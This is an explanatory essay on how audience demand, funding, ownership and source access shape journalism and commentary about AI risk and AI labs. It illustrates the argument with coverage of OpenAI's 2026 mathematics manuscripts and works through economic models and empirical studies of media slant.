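# How audience incentives shape journalism and commentary on AI risk and AI labs

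## Who writes about AI, who pays for it, and what slant means

News reports are one of the main ways adults learn about new technologies, according to *Briefing #1*, a July 2025 paper from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. Reports on artificial intelligence (AI) come from national newspapers, trade sites, and newsletters and podcasts that one or two people produce. All of these outlets need money, and the people who supply it, or whose attention brings it in, often already hold firm views about AI. Scholars of the press have long asked how far such views shape political news. The same question applies to journalism and commentary on the risks of AI and on AI labs, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models.

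On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, covering 372 open problems and all produced by a model it had not released. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also offered versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof's logic. In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, Palazzolo told subscribers to The Information, a news site for the technology industry, that mathematicians were probably feeling the anxiety software engineers had felt for months. Two days after the release, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, gave its readers a different story in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had found a sign error that broke one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on.

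Both headlines are true, if "beat" is read loosely, but they leave opposite impressions and omit things readers would want to know. "How OpenAI Beat Math" gives no hint of the failed attempts, and a headline about withdrawals leaves out the machine-checked proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallied the results within four days. OpenAI had put about 4,000 problems to the model, and roughly nine in ten yielded nothing. Of the 372 that yielded something, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Fourteen manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three were withdrawn, or 0.4% of the manuscripts.

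Slant means selecting, omitting or framing true or disputed facts so that a report favours one impression. It differs from error and from lying, and it need not be deliberate. For example, a site about retractions will lead with retractions. Timing can also affect what a report covers. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) appeared on the technology site Engadget on 7 October, the day OpenAI announced the withdrawals, and Dent may well have written it before the news was out. The definition includes disputed facts because much of the argument about AI risk concerns events that have not happened, for which nobody can yet produce the equivalent of a Lean proof.

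Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quoted a balanced passage from Scientific American. The magazine reported that mathematicians would need months to learn whether the proofs held new ideas or were "mostly mash-ups of existing techniques", but that many were already verified in Lean and so almost certainly correct. One Slashdot reader copied just the phrase about mash-ups into a comment and wrote beneath it, "Yes. This." That is only one comment among many, but it illustrates a difficulty for balanced reporting. Readers pick out the parts they want, and editors who watch them learn what those parts are.

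### Two origins of slant

Slant is demand-driven when an outlet adopts it because its audience prefers it, and supply-driven when it comes from owners, funders, reporters or sources, whatever the audience prefers. For example, if a newsletter plays down every advance in AI because subscribers like it and would leave otherwise, the slant is demand-driven. If the writer would do so for any readership, or does so because a funder wants it, the slant is supply-driven.

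The text of the newsletter might be identical whether its slant is supply-driven or demand-driven. A new owner or reporter can remove supply-driven slant, but demand-driven slant should survive either change because the successor faces the same readers. A rival outlet that wants those readers also has reason to copy it. Economists have built formal models of demand-driven slant. Readers cannot tell from a single headline which kind is at work. For example, Retraction Watch's readers come for retractions and its editors set up the site to report them, so a headline about a retraction fits both explanations.

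### Boosters, sceptics and risk-warners

Commentators on AI fall roughly into three camps. Boosters stress AI's benefits and rapid progress and usually oppose slowing it. Sceptics think AI's abilities or business prospects are greatly overstated. Risk-warners think AI may become powerful enough to cause catastrophe. Many commentators hold a mixture of these positions.

Sceptics and risk-warners can respond differently to the same results. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from Astra, then its next major model, on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and other fields. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic, applauded the mathematics but doubted that the ability would generalise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer and risk-warner, concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model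 Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that "AI is getting more capable." For him, growing capability is the reason to worry, though a booster could agree with his sentence and take it as good news.

Boosters and risk-warners tend to agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether anyone should slow it down. Sceptics and risk-warners both criticise the labs, but for nearly incompatible reasons. Sceptics complain that the products fall short of the companies' claims, while risk-warners worry that the products might live up to them.

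This is why "critic" is a poor label. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, relayed a Semafor story in which the "critics" included the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Elsewhere "AI critic" commonly means someone like Marcus. The ambiguity matters for understanding audience demand, because an audience of "critics" might want to hear that AI is failing or that it is frighteningly good, and a writer who satisfies one group will annoy the other.

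Dividing the field in two causes a similar problem. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which is hostile to people who warn about AI risk, sets "AI optimists" who build against "AI doomsayers" who want to stop them, leaving no place for sceptics. An employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism drew a different division in the discussion beneath *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay the employee posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025, complaining that most articles default to either fully embracing the companies' claims or blanket scepticism. Another participant agreed, but blamed writers who reworked press releases or voiced distaste for Silicon Valley instead of giving reasons. This reader thought an article could be excellent even if it took an extreme position, as long as it made a real case that AI is "fancy autocomplete" or that it will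 run out of control by 2027. The correction is useful because an article that takes an extreme position but lays out the contrary evidence may be less slanted than a moderate one that hides it.

### How coverage earns its money

An outlet funded by advertising earns more when more people click, and it has little reason to care whether its articles persuade them. In 2023, Columbia Journalism Review examined the first months of coverage of OpenAI's ChatGPT and linked its "breathless" tone to collapsing advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for traffic from search engines. "It is systemic," said Paris Martineau, then a technology reporter at The Information. Alarming stories seem to do well under these conditions. According to Freethink, Steve Rose of the Guardian said in a 2023 post that his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion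 on best cases. Rose has since deleted the post, and one pair of articles cannot show whether fear or a better headline drew the extra readers. Some sites also take a commission on sales. eWeek, which published Harvey's report on Astra, discloses that it may make money when readers click on links to its partners, which favours articles about products.

Outlets that rely on subscriptions need readers to renew, not just click. This can favour depth and accuracy, since people who use the news at work will drop a source that misleads them. It can also favour agreement. A writer who depends on a few thousand like-minded subscribers risks audience capture, in which the writer's positions shift toward, or become fixed at, what the audience rewards. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether subscribers lose anything by being wrong, as investors do and people who read about AI for pleasure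 or companionship mostly do not.

Sponsors pay to reach particular kinds of people, so a small podcast with an audience of founders and investors can earn more per listener than a large one with a general audience. The host then has reason to keep those listeners and to stay on good terms with companies that may be both sponsors and guests. Few outlets rely on a single source of money. The Information sells group subscriptions and brand partnerships, and in the autumn of 2025 it held an event in New York where subscribers heard leaders in AI research, robotics and venture capital. An article that pleases the subscribers may not please the speakers.

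The audience matters even less when the money comes from owners, grant-makers or the labs themselves. An owner with money from elsewhere can run an outlet at a loss, so its staff depend on the owner's willingness to keep funding it rather than on readers. Grants, such as those the Tarbell Center makes to reporters, pay for work that web traffic would not fund, on subjects the donor thinks are important. AI labs also pay publishers to license their articles for training models or answering users' questions, which gives publishers a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies their reporters cover. A licensing deal does not prove that this reason influences the newsroom.

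### A small press corps

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at the Tarbell Center, gave the best available estimate of how many journalists cover AI, which is about 20 full time worldwide and roughly 100 part time. *The Case for Journalism on AI* gives no method for these figures, which exclude the fellows Tarbell places in newsrooms. Tarbell raises money by arguing that the field has too few people, so it benefits from a low figure. The estimate dates from early 2025, and the number is almost certainly higher now. Talking Biz News' *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* reported that the editor in chief of the technology site ZDNet had left to run The Deep View, a start-up that covers AI. In 2026 the Washington Post hired Miriam Waldvogel, a new mathematics graduate, to cover technology and AI, according to Talking Biz News' *A tech columnist departure noted by AI*.

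Even if the true figure is now several times Hashim's, it is small for an industry of this size. The preferences of a handful of reporters, or of the few sources they all call, can influence a large share of the coverage. When a lab makes a big announcement, people who usually cover other subjects do much of the writing.

### Telling demand from its rivals

To establish whether an audience's wishes explain a slant, it helps to know what the audience already believed, who paid for the report, and what the primary document (the research paper, company announcement or court filing) contained. Unless the audience's earlier beliefs are known, nobody can say that a report flattered it. The slant to be explained is the difference between the report and the primary document, and sometimes there is none.

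The last question is what happened later. In October 2026 Decrypt, a technology news site, reported under the headline "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. Less than two months later The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) relayed the view of DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Someone who read only the October report would have been left with a view that the lab's chief no longer shared. But both accounts came from DeepMind, so neither amounts to feedback, which is independent evidence that lets readers find out whether a report was right. A Lean proof is an unusually pure form of feedback. Most claims about AI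 risk offer nothing like it, so an outlet that slants its coverage of them is less likely to be found out.

Slant can have causes other than audience demand, and each leaves different evidence. The simplest is that the writer sincerely believes the view. This is a good explanation when the writer held the view before it had an audience, or keeps it when readers object. If ownership causes the slant, coverage should change when an outlet gets a new owner.

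The influence of access to sources is harder to see from outside. Reporters need interviews, early briefings and leaks, and a company can withhold them. If access causes slant, coverage should favour the company the reporter depends on, even when readers dislike that company. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of chatbots "tends to be led by what the companies say" the technology will do. Access could explain this, but lack of expertise could explain it equally well, since a reporter who cannot judge a technical claim can do little except repeat or dismiss it.

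By 2024, reporters' lack of AI expertise was serious enough that the Pulitzer Center, a journalism charity, planned to train 1,000 journalists. Nieman Lab (2024) described the first session, at Berkeley, where Karen Hao, who had covered AI for years, taught about 40 reporters the basics. Haste makes the problem worse. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto described newsrooms that report each release and never return to ask "Did the product actually work?" Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic added that reporters swarm to whatever fills their own social media feeds. Neither habit depends on what the audience believes about AI. But if inexperience and haste were the only causes, mistakes would lean toward the latest press release at every outlet. When two outlets err in opposite directions, each toward its own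 readers' views, there must be another cause.

Audience demand may still not explain a writer's slant. In reader selection, readers gather around a writer who already agrees with them. This looks like audience capture because the writer and the paying readers agree closely, but the writer's views have not changed. Telling the two apart takes a dated record of what the writer argued before the readers arrived.

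## Why outlets slant toward what readers already believe: two economic models

Two economic models show how demand from readers can lead outlets to slant news toward what those readers already believe. Economists traditionally assumed that people read news for information and that competing outlets lose customers if they mislead them, which would leave little reason for such slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, instead assumed that readers enjoy hearing that they are right. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assumed that readers want only the truth, and showed that outlets may still slant toward what readers believe.

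### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer begin with two reports much like the headlines about OpenAI's manuscripts. Official figures show unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%, and one newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" while another runs "Turnaround in Sight".

Their model turns the story into numbers. An outlet receives data d, a single figure that sums up the evidence, and publishes a report n = d + s, where s is the slant. If s is zero, the outlet has reported the evidence straight. A reader who already believes the answer is b gets this much satisfaction, or utility, from the report:

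U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

The first term, ū, is what reading the news is worth to this person before accounting for slant, contradiction, or the price, P. The letter χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, which wastes time because the reader has to work out what really happened. The letter φ (phi) measures how much the reader dislikes contradiction, and n − b is the distance between the report and the reader's belief. Slant and this distance are both squared, so a slant of 20 annoys the reader four times as much as a slant of 10.

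The outlet first commits to a rule for slanting whatever data may arrive, then sets a price. Before the data arrive, readers decide whether to buy based on how much they expect to enjoy the outlet on average. Those who buy aren't deceived, because they already have a general sense of the outlet's leanings.

Take a single outlet whose readers all believe b. It can charge them whatever the reading is worth to them, so it earns most by making the reading as agreeable as possible. That means choosing s to minimise χs² + φ(d + s − b)². Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and solving for s gives

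s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

The outlet's report is therefore a weighted average of what readers believe and what the evidence shows. The weight on belief rises with readers' dislike of being contradicted (φ) and falls with their dislike of slant (χ). If φ is zero, readers want only information and the outlet does not slant.

Suppose an outlet rates a new AI model on a danger scale from 0 to 100. The evidence supports a rating of 10, every reader believes 30, and readers dislike slant and contradiction equally, so χ = φ. The formula gives a slant of 10 and a report of 20. If χ and φ are both 1, reporting the true 10 causes the reader 400 points of annoyance, all from contradiction, and reporting 30 also causes 400, all from slant. Reporting 20 causes only 200, with 100 from each.

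An outlet that slants toward its readers' beliefs can understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. If the evidence in this example had come to 60, the outlet would have reported 45 to the same worried readers, playing the danger down. In principle, people who warn about AI risk could get news that is too calm if events were worse than they feared.

Mullainathan and Shleifer also derive a theory of spin from the formula. The outlet slants the data toward its readers' beliefs, but its report still depends on the data, so whoever chooses which data reach the outlet first has a good deal of influence. In their example, a politician announces the discovery of a foreign spy, which turns the conversation to espionage and away from lax administration. An AI lab that picks which test results to publish is in a similar position. If the lab in the invented case releases only results that come to 4,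 the report falls from 20 to 17, even though the outlet still follows the same formula.

### One belief or many

A second outlet does not reduce slant when readers all believe the same thing. Each outlet in the example would still report 20, because nobody would buy from a rival that reported 10. Competition only lowers the price, which falls to zero in the model, and adding more outlets makes no further difference. Mullainathan and Shleifer expected to find this pattern in coverage of foreign countries and crime, where a nation's readers often agree. It could also describe a cluster of AI newsletters that all serve one like-minded community.

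Now suppose readers disagree, with beliefs about the AI model spread evenly from 0 to 30 and the evidence still at 10. An outlet without rivals wants to keep readers at both ends of this range, so it slants toward the middle, 15, and reports 12.5. It reports exactly 12.5 only if the evidence also averages 15 over many stories. Otherwise, it slants toward a point between that average and the middle of its readers' beliefs. If beliefs are too far apart, it gives up on some readers. Within those limits, a monopolist serving a divided public reports something close to the truth.

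When two outlets compete, Mullainathan and Shleifer find that each slants toward a point one and a half times as far from the centre of readers' beliefs as the most extreme reader on its side. In the example, the centre is 15 and the most extreme readers are 15 points away from it, so the outlets aim 22.5 points away, at −7.5 (which is off the scale) and 37.5. Each report falls halfway between the outlet's target and the evidence, which is 10, so the outlets print 1.25 and 23.75. Both reports are further from the evidence than the 12.5 that a single outlet would print.

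Price competition explains why rival outlets would move so far apart that they aim beyond their own most extreme readers. Two similar outlets have to undercut each other to win the reader in the middle, who finds them nearly interchangeable. As they move apart, a small discount tempts that reader less, so both can charge more. But an outlet that moves away also loses some middle readers to its rival. The table applies the model's price formulas to the example, with χ and φ both set to 1. The rival keeps aiming at 37.5 while the outlet on the reassuring side tries three targets, and both reset their prices each time.

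| Target of the reassuring outlet | Price it can charge | Share of readers | Income per potential reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (its most extreme reader) | 609 | 54% | 330 |
| −7.5 | 675 | 50% | 338 |
| −15 | 722 | 46% | 331 |

Prices and the reader's annoyance are measured in the same units. An outlet that moves from 0 to −7.5 loses some readers but more than makes up for them with a higher price. If it moves on to −15, it loses too many. A single owner of both titles would not have this reason to go past the extremes, because the two titles would not be competing on price.

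The result depends on some demanding assumptions. Readers must value news enough that all of them buy from one outlet or the other. Otherwise, the two outlets move closer together and may end up within the range of their readers' beliefs. The outlets must also compete on price. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of this literature, describes a model by Gabszewicz and colleagues in which newspapers sell their readers' attention to advertisers, which moderates the differences between the newspapers and can reduce their price to zero. In other models without price competition, rivals converge on the same position. This suggests that paid newsletters have a stronger incentive to slant beyond their audience's own views than free sites that depend on clicks.

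Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that a new, more balanced outlet does not necessarily make its competitors more balanced. Some researchers had suggested that more Western news in the Arab world would moderate opinion there. Mullainathan and Shleifer replied that the people who tuned in would mostly be those already sympathetic to it, while existing networks might move further away from it to stay distinct.

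### The reader of every outlet

The same divided market that serves most people badly can serve very well the person Mullainathan and Shleifer call the conscientious reader, who reads everything available but is too unusual for any outlet to cater to.

Suppose the evidence on the invented AI model consists of 100 test findings, 10 worrying and 90 reassuring, and the outlets slant by leaving findings out. The reassuring outlet prints all 90 reassuring findings and one worrying one, which gives an impression of about 1 on the danger scale. Its rival prints all 10 worrying findings and 32 reassuring ones, which gives an impression of about 24. Each outlet prints the findings the other omits, so anyone who reads both has all 100 and can work out the true figure, 10. Averaging the two impressions would give 12.5 instead.

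In the earlier case, where all readers believe 30, both outlets print the 10 worrying findings and the same 40 reassuring ones. Both omit the same 50, so in the model a second subscription adds nothing. This is why Mullainathan and Shleifer concluded that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does. Similarly, someone who follows five AI newsletters written for the same audience learns little more than someone who follows one.

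This model assumes, however, that outlets can omit facts but not misstate them. If they can do both, a second outlet may add falsehoods of its own. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models one reader and two sources that want opposite decisions from her. Each source risks reputational or legal penalties for misreporting, and larger misstatements bring larger penalties. Adding the second source helps the reader when the penalties it faces are high enough. As those penalties rise, the newcomer's own distortions disappear, but it can still expose the incumbent's. A reader who is sceptical enough may do better with a single source, because her suspicion forces it to be nearly honest. Reading an AI enthusiast alongside someone who warns of AI risk is therefore most useful when both would face penalties for getting the facts wrong.

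### Readers who want only the truth

A reader can rationally prefer an outlet that leans their way, even without enjoying flattery. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a reader who has no time to study the evidence and wants a simple verdict to act on. Someone who would support a pause in AI development at a 5% risk of disaster gets little help from an outlet that warns readers only when the risk reaches 50%. This model explains only what outlets choose to emphasise, because a rational reader gains nothing from an outlet that reports the opposite of what it found.

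Gentzkow and Shapiro explain why even outright distortion can survive. Readers in their model care only about accuracy but cannot observe it directly, so they judge each outlet by whether its reports sound right. An outlet that contradicts something they are fairly sure of looks unreliable to them, which is a reasonable conclusion given what they know.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a new AI model is dangerous. She finds an unfamiliar source and thinks it equally likely that the source is always right or that it flips a coin. She expects a perfect source to report "dangerous" with 80% probability and a coin-flipper with 50%, so her overall chance of hearing "dangerous" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 65%. The perfect source accounts for 40 of those 65 points, so if she hears "dangerous", her trust in the source rises from 50% to 62%. If she hears "safe", the same calculation gives 10 points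 out of 35, and her trust falls to 29%. She ends up trusting the source more than twice as much if it agrees with her, even though she has no wish for agreement.

An ordinary outlet can anticipate this. Suppose its evidence is right nine times in ten, and a reader thinks the outlet is equally likely to be ordinary or perfect. If she expected it to report its evidence faithfully, she would put the chance that it is perfect at 52% after a report of "dangerous" and 43% after a report of "safe". The outlet would then do better to report "dangerous" whatever it found, so her expectation could not last. But always reporting "dangerous" would fail too, because she would learn that only a perfect outlet reports "safe" and would trust an outlet more for doing so.

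The balance lies in between. In the version of the model that Gentzkow and colleagues work through, the ordinary outlet misreports just often enough that neither answer raises or lowers its standing. If p is the reader's confidence that the model is dangerous and π (pi) the accuracy of the outlet's evidence, the share of "safe" findings that the outlet turns into "dangerous" ones is

(2p − 1)(1 − π) / [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)]

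With p at 0.8 and π at 0.9, this comes to 23%. Out of 100 such AI models, the reader expects the outlet's evidence to point to danger in 74 and to safety in 26. The reader expects a perfect outlet to report danger in 80, so the ordinary outlet reports six of its 26 "safe" findings as danger to reach 80 as well.

The share the outlet flips grows as readers become more confident, reaching eight of 18 at 90% confidence. It shrinks as the evidence improves, and there is no distortion when readers have no leaning either way. In equilibrium, readers' trust in the outlet stays at 50% whichever answer it gives, so distortion does not improve its reputation. Readers are less well informed, fewer of them may read the outlet, and it can earn less than if it had been forced to be honest. The outlet cannot credibly promise honesty, because it would gain by breaking the promise as soon as readers believed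 it.

### When competition and feedback help

In both models, outlets slant toward their readers' beliefs, but competition affects the slant differently. When readers enjoy agreement, a new competitor leaves the slant unchanged or makes it worse. But a competitor can reduce it when readers judge outlets by plausibility, because they can check one outlet against the other. An outlet that reports "dangerous" may no longer seem plausible if an independent rival gives good grounds for "safe". In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this benefit comes from outlets with separate owners. The outlets presumably need separate evidence too. Readers can't check articles against each other if they all paraphrase one lab's announcement, which must be common with so few specialist reporters on AI.

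Feedback works in the same way, and the prediction about it is more useful for AI. In the earlier example, the source might be perfect or might be flipping coins. If the reader learns that the AI model is safe before she decides whether to trust the source, her trust is 67% if it reported "safe" and zero if it reported "dangerous", because a perfect source would not have made that mistake. An outlet that expects the truth to come out therefore has much less reason to distort its findings. In the economic model, distortion falls as the chance of feedback rises and disappears when feedback is certain. Gentzkow and colleagues think this helps explain why slant is lower in news about sport, weather and election results than in news about the effects of a fiscal stimulus or about climate change.

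The model implies that outlets should slant claims about distant catastrophe more than claims about a product that anyone can try. This argument is not in the paper, but it follows from the role of feedback in the model. If a reviewer writes that a coding assistant cannot fix simple bugs, subscribers can test the claim the same afternoon. But if a columnist writes that AI will probably escape human control within decades, or that it never could, subscribers will not find out whether the claim is wrong in time to cancel, because each year without a catastrophe is consistent with both views. The evidence about catastrophe is also weaker, and in the model's formula weaker evidence increases distortion even when the chance of feedback is the same.

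If the inference holds, outlets with worried readers would overstate the danger and outlets with unworried readers would understate it. It doesn't cover everything written to warn of AI risk, because a forecast that names a capability and a date can be checked against events more easily than a general warning. A sceptic's claim that AI cannot do a particular task can be proved wrong in a similar way. The inference would also fail if readers were much less sure about catastrophe than about products, because outlets have little to slant toward when readers are undecided.

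If readers enjoy agreement, feedback has no such direct effect, since they already know roughly how their outlet leans. Feedback would matter only if exposing slant made it more unpleasant for readers or more damaging to the outlet, which would mean a larger χ. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that their results would be the same if slanting hurt the outlet's reputation instead of annoying readers.

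### Convictions, bad news and social media

In both models, outlets have no opinions of their own and would argue either side if it were profitable, which poorly describes many people who write about AI. The models also can't be used to distinguish outlets that cater to their readers from readers who choose outlets they already agree with, because sincere writers with a wide range of views would divide up the audience in much the same way.

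*Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) models slant as starting with journalists, who accept lower pay in return for freedom to write as they like, whether to advance a cause or a career. Readers grow suspicious and will pay less for the product, but the outlet may save more on wages than it loses in sales. Slant can therefore be profitable even when no reader wants it, and a rival does not necessarily drive it out. Baron cited American pay in 2002 as an illustration, when reporters earned an average of $39,160 and public relations specialists, whose work takes similar skills, earned $46,590.

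Researchers can partly measure how much individual journalists affect slant by following them from one employer to the next. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) did this with more than nine million articles published by almost 300 American newspapers between 2013 and 2018. They measured slant by training a language model to classify articles by whether they resembled those that Republican or Democratic politicians shared on Twitter. When journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles moved 77% of the way from the old newspaper's average to the new one's. That figure would be 100% if journalists' convictions had no effect on their articles, and zero if they wrote only from conviction. In the estimated model, journalists explained 10% of the variation in slant between articles.

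Most journalists adapt to where they work, though not completely. What they carry from one outlet to another need not be ideology, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledge, since reporters also take their sources and specialities along. The newspaper's large effect does not prove that readers are responsible, because it could also come from owners and editors. The figures are least informative about single-author newsletters, where there is no separate employer to adapt to and the writer's convictions probably count for more.

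Neither model includes the appeal of bad news. In the first, readers value a report only for being close to their beliefs and free of slant, so someone who thinks AI is harmless has no interest in a frightening headline. In reality that person may well click on it. The model can be extended by adding a term αn to the reader's utility, where α (alpha) measures the appeal of alarm. Every outlet's report then rises by α/[2(χ + φ)], whatever its readers believe. This suggests a way to tell the two forces apart, since catering to belief moves rival outlets in opposite directions, while an appetite for alarm makes them all more alarming.

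*Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of polarising news content, found that emotive articles attracted attention but did not turn readers into subscribers, perhaps because confrontational writing makes a newspaper look shallow or partisan. In one of its tests, left-leaning readers even read more articles from the other side, which counts against the theory that people avoid contradiction.

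Social media fits the models even less well, because readers there often do not choose an outlet. A ranking algorithm picks individual stories for them, and the company that runs it profits from their attention whether or not they would have paid for the source. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which a platform that maximises engagement tilts its algorithm toward filter bubbles, where people see mostly what they already agree with, and so amplifies misinformation. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), claims that used emotional techniques were more likely to come from social media than from other outlets, even with topic, language and date held constant. A writer who depends on such platforms to find new subscribers has to produce articles that the algorithm will promote,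 which may not be the articles readers want.

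## What readers click on and pay for: the measured evidence

The two economic models predict that outlets slant toward their readers' beliefs, but they explain the slant differently and don't predict its size. Economists have studied its size and causes using newspaper archives, television transcripts, experiments and browsing records covering millions of visits. Nearly all of this evidence concerns party politics or general news. None of the studies described here measured demand for AI coverage, so their results apply to it only under certain conditions.

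### Newspapers and their readers' politics

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Politicians choose some phrases for effect. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked the 1,000 phrases that best distinguished the two parties that year and counted them in each newspaper's articles, leaving out opinion pieces where they could.

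They turned the counts into a score in two steps. First, they estimated how a politician's use of each phrase varied with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the politician's constituency. Then they found the vote share that best fitted each newspaper's mix of phrases. A newspaper with a score of 47 uses a mix of phrases similar to that of a member of Congress whose constituency gave Bush 47% of the vote. The score only compares newspapers with one another, so it cannot show that any of them misled its readers.

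To work out which slant would sell best, Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at circulation by zip code, using political donations to estimate how Republican each area was. Right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in Republican areas, even within a single city. From this pattern, they estimated how quickly a newspaper loses readers as its slant moves away from the readers' own views. They used a squared distance, like the one in Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula. They then calculated the most profitable slant for each of 290 newspapers, which averaged 46.0, while the newspapers' actual slant averaged 47.3. A typical newspaper that moved about four points from its most profitable slant would lose 18% of its variable profit, though the margin of error runs from zero to nearly 40%.

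Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant between newspapers. Among newspapers in the same state, readers' politics explained 22% and owners explained 4%, though the 4% could be due to chance. The slant score is imprecise. When Gentzkow and Shapiro tested it on members of Congress, whose constituencies' votes they knew, it captured only 37% of the variation, which suggests that the other 63% is noise. If the same is true of newspapers, readers' politics account for about half of the real differences in slant.

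To test whether newspapers were instead changing their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from its church attendance in earlier decades, which newspapers are unlikely to have influenced. They got a similar result. They also doubted that newspapers match their readers only because local journalists share local opinions. Journalists' salaries were roughly 10% of variable profit, so hiring outsiders willing to write what readers wanted would pay off unless they cost almost three times as much as local ones.

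### When owners change the news

Television is a clear case in which owners matter. *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant* (Andrews, 2019) describes Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain's study of Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned 191 American television stations. They compared stations that Sinclair had bought with other stations in the same markets. In their summary for LSE (2019), they reported that the share of news devoted to national politics rose by about 25% after the takeover, mostly at the expense of local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right, becoming more like that of Fox News. Their audiences shrank slightly, which is hard to explain if Sinclair was giving viewers what they wanted.

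The newspaper and television findings are compatible because Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how much owners matter on average, across many companies that may have had little interest in changing the news, while the Sinclair findings show what one determined owner can do. Sinclair's loss of viewers was small enough for a commercial broadcaster to bear, and an owner with other income, such as an AI lab that buys a talk show, could bear a larger one.

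A slant that starts with one outlet's owners can also spread when it changes local politics and other outlets' editors follow their readers. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2025) examines local newspapers between 1995 and 2008. It isolates the influence of Fox News by using the channel's position in the cable line-up, which affects how many people watch it. Where more people watched Fox News, local newspapers moved to the right several years later, apparently in large part because local political preferences had changed.

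*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, August 2026) reviews this research and concludes that it is still an open question whether slant comes mainly from readers or from the people who produce the news. It also notes that every study that scores whole outlets misses the variation within them. Braghieri and colleagues scored individual articles from the 100 most-visited American news sites and found that differences between outlets accounted for only a third of the variation in slant. The rest was between articles in the same outlet, which the outlet's typical reader cannot explain.

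### Offering readers a slanted newsletter

People may buy like-minded news because they enjoy agreement or because they think it is more accurate, and circulation figures cannot distinguish between these motives. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tried to separate them in experiments with more than 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

In one experiment, participants learned that the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office had studied a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage. The office estimated that the plan would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The Boston Herald had published one article that gave only the job losses and another, four days later, that gave both figures. The researchers told half of the participants about the first article and half about the second. They then offered everyone a weekly newsletter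 of the Herald's top stories on economic policy.

A second experiment reversed the politics, using a Republican healthcare plan. The budget office had estimated that the plan would cut the deficit by more than $100 billion and increase the number of uninsured people by more than 20 million. The slanted article gave only the insurance figure. In both experiments the slanted article was accurate but incomplete. The table shows how the share of people who signed up changed when they were told about the slanted article instead of the complete one.

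| Participants | Article slanted to the right | Article slanted to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | Up 0.5 points (could be chance) | Down 5.2 points, or 27% |
| Biden voters | Down 8.6 points, or 48% | Down 2.6 points (could be chance) |

Both groups thought a slanted Herald was less accurate, whichever side it favoured, but only slant toward the opposing side clearly reduced sign-ups. If participants had wanted only accuracy, both kinds of slant should have put them off, so they must have valued agreement with their own views too. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and agreement mattered about equally.

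Slant toward the participants' own side did not clearly attract them either. They tolerated it, which is weaker demand than "telling readers what they want to hear" suggests. An editor whose readers are all on one side would lose few subscribers by leaving out an awkward fact, but might not gain any. The experiment was too imprecise to rule out a gain, though, and among Trump voters the margin of error allows an increase of up to 4.5 points. It also measured newsletter sign-ups rather than payments, although in a separate experiment the researchers found that sign-ups strongly predicted what people would pay for a newspaper subscription.

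Readers who tolerate slant may also place little value on fact-checking. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022), in *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, offered Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and told some of them that its stories would be fact-checked. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but had little effect on overall demand, which rose among moderates and fell among people with strong views. When the source was on the other side, fact-checking raised demand among all Democrats.

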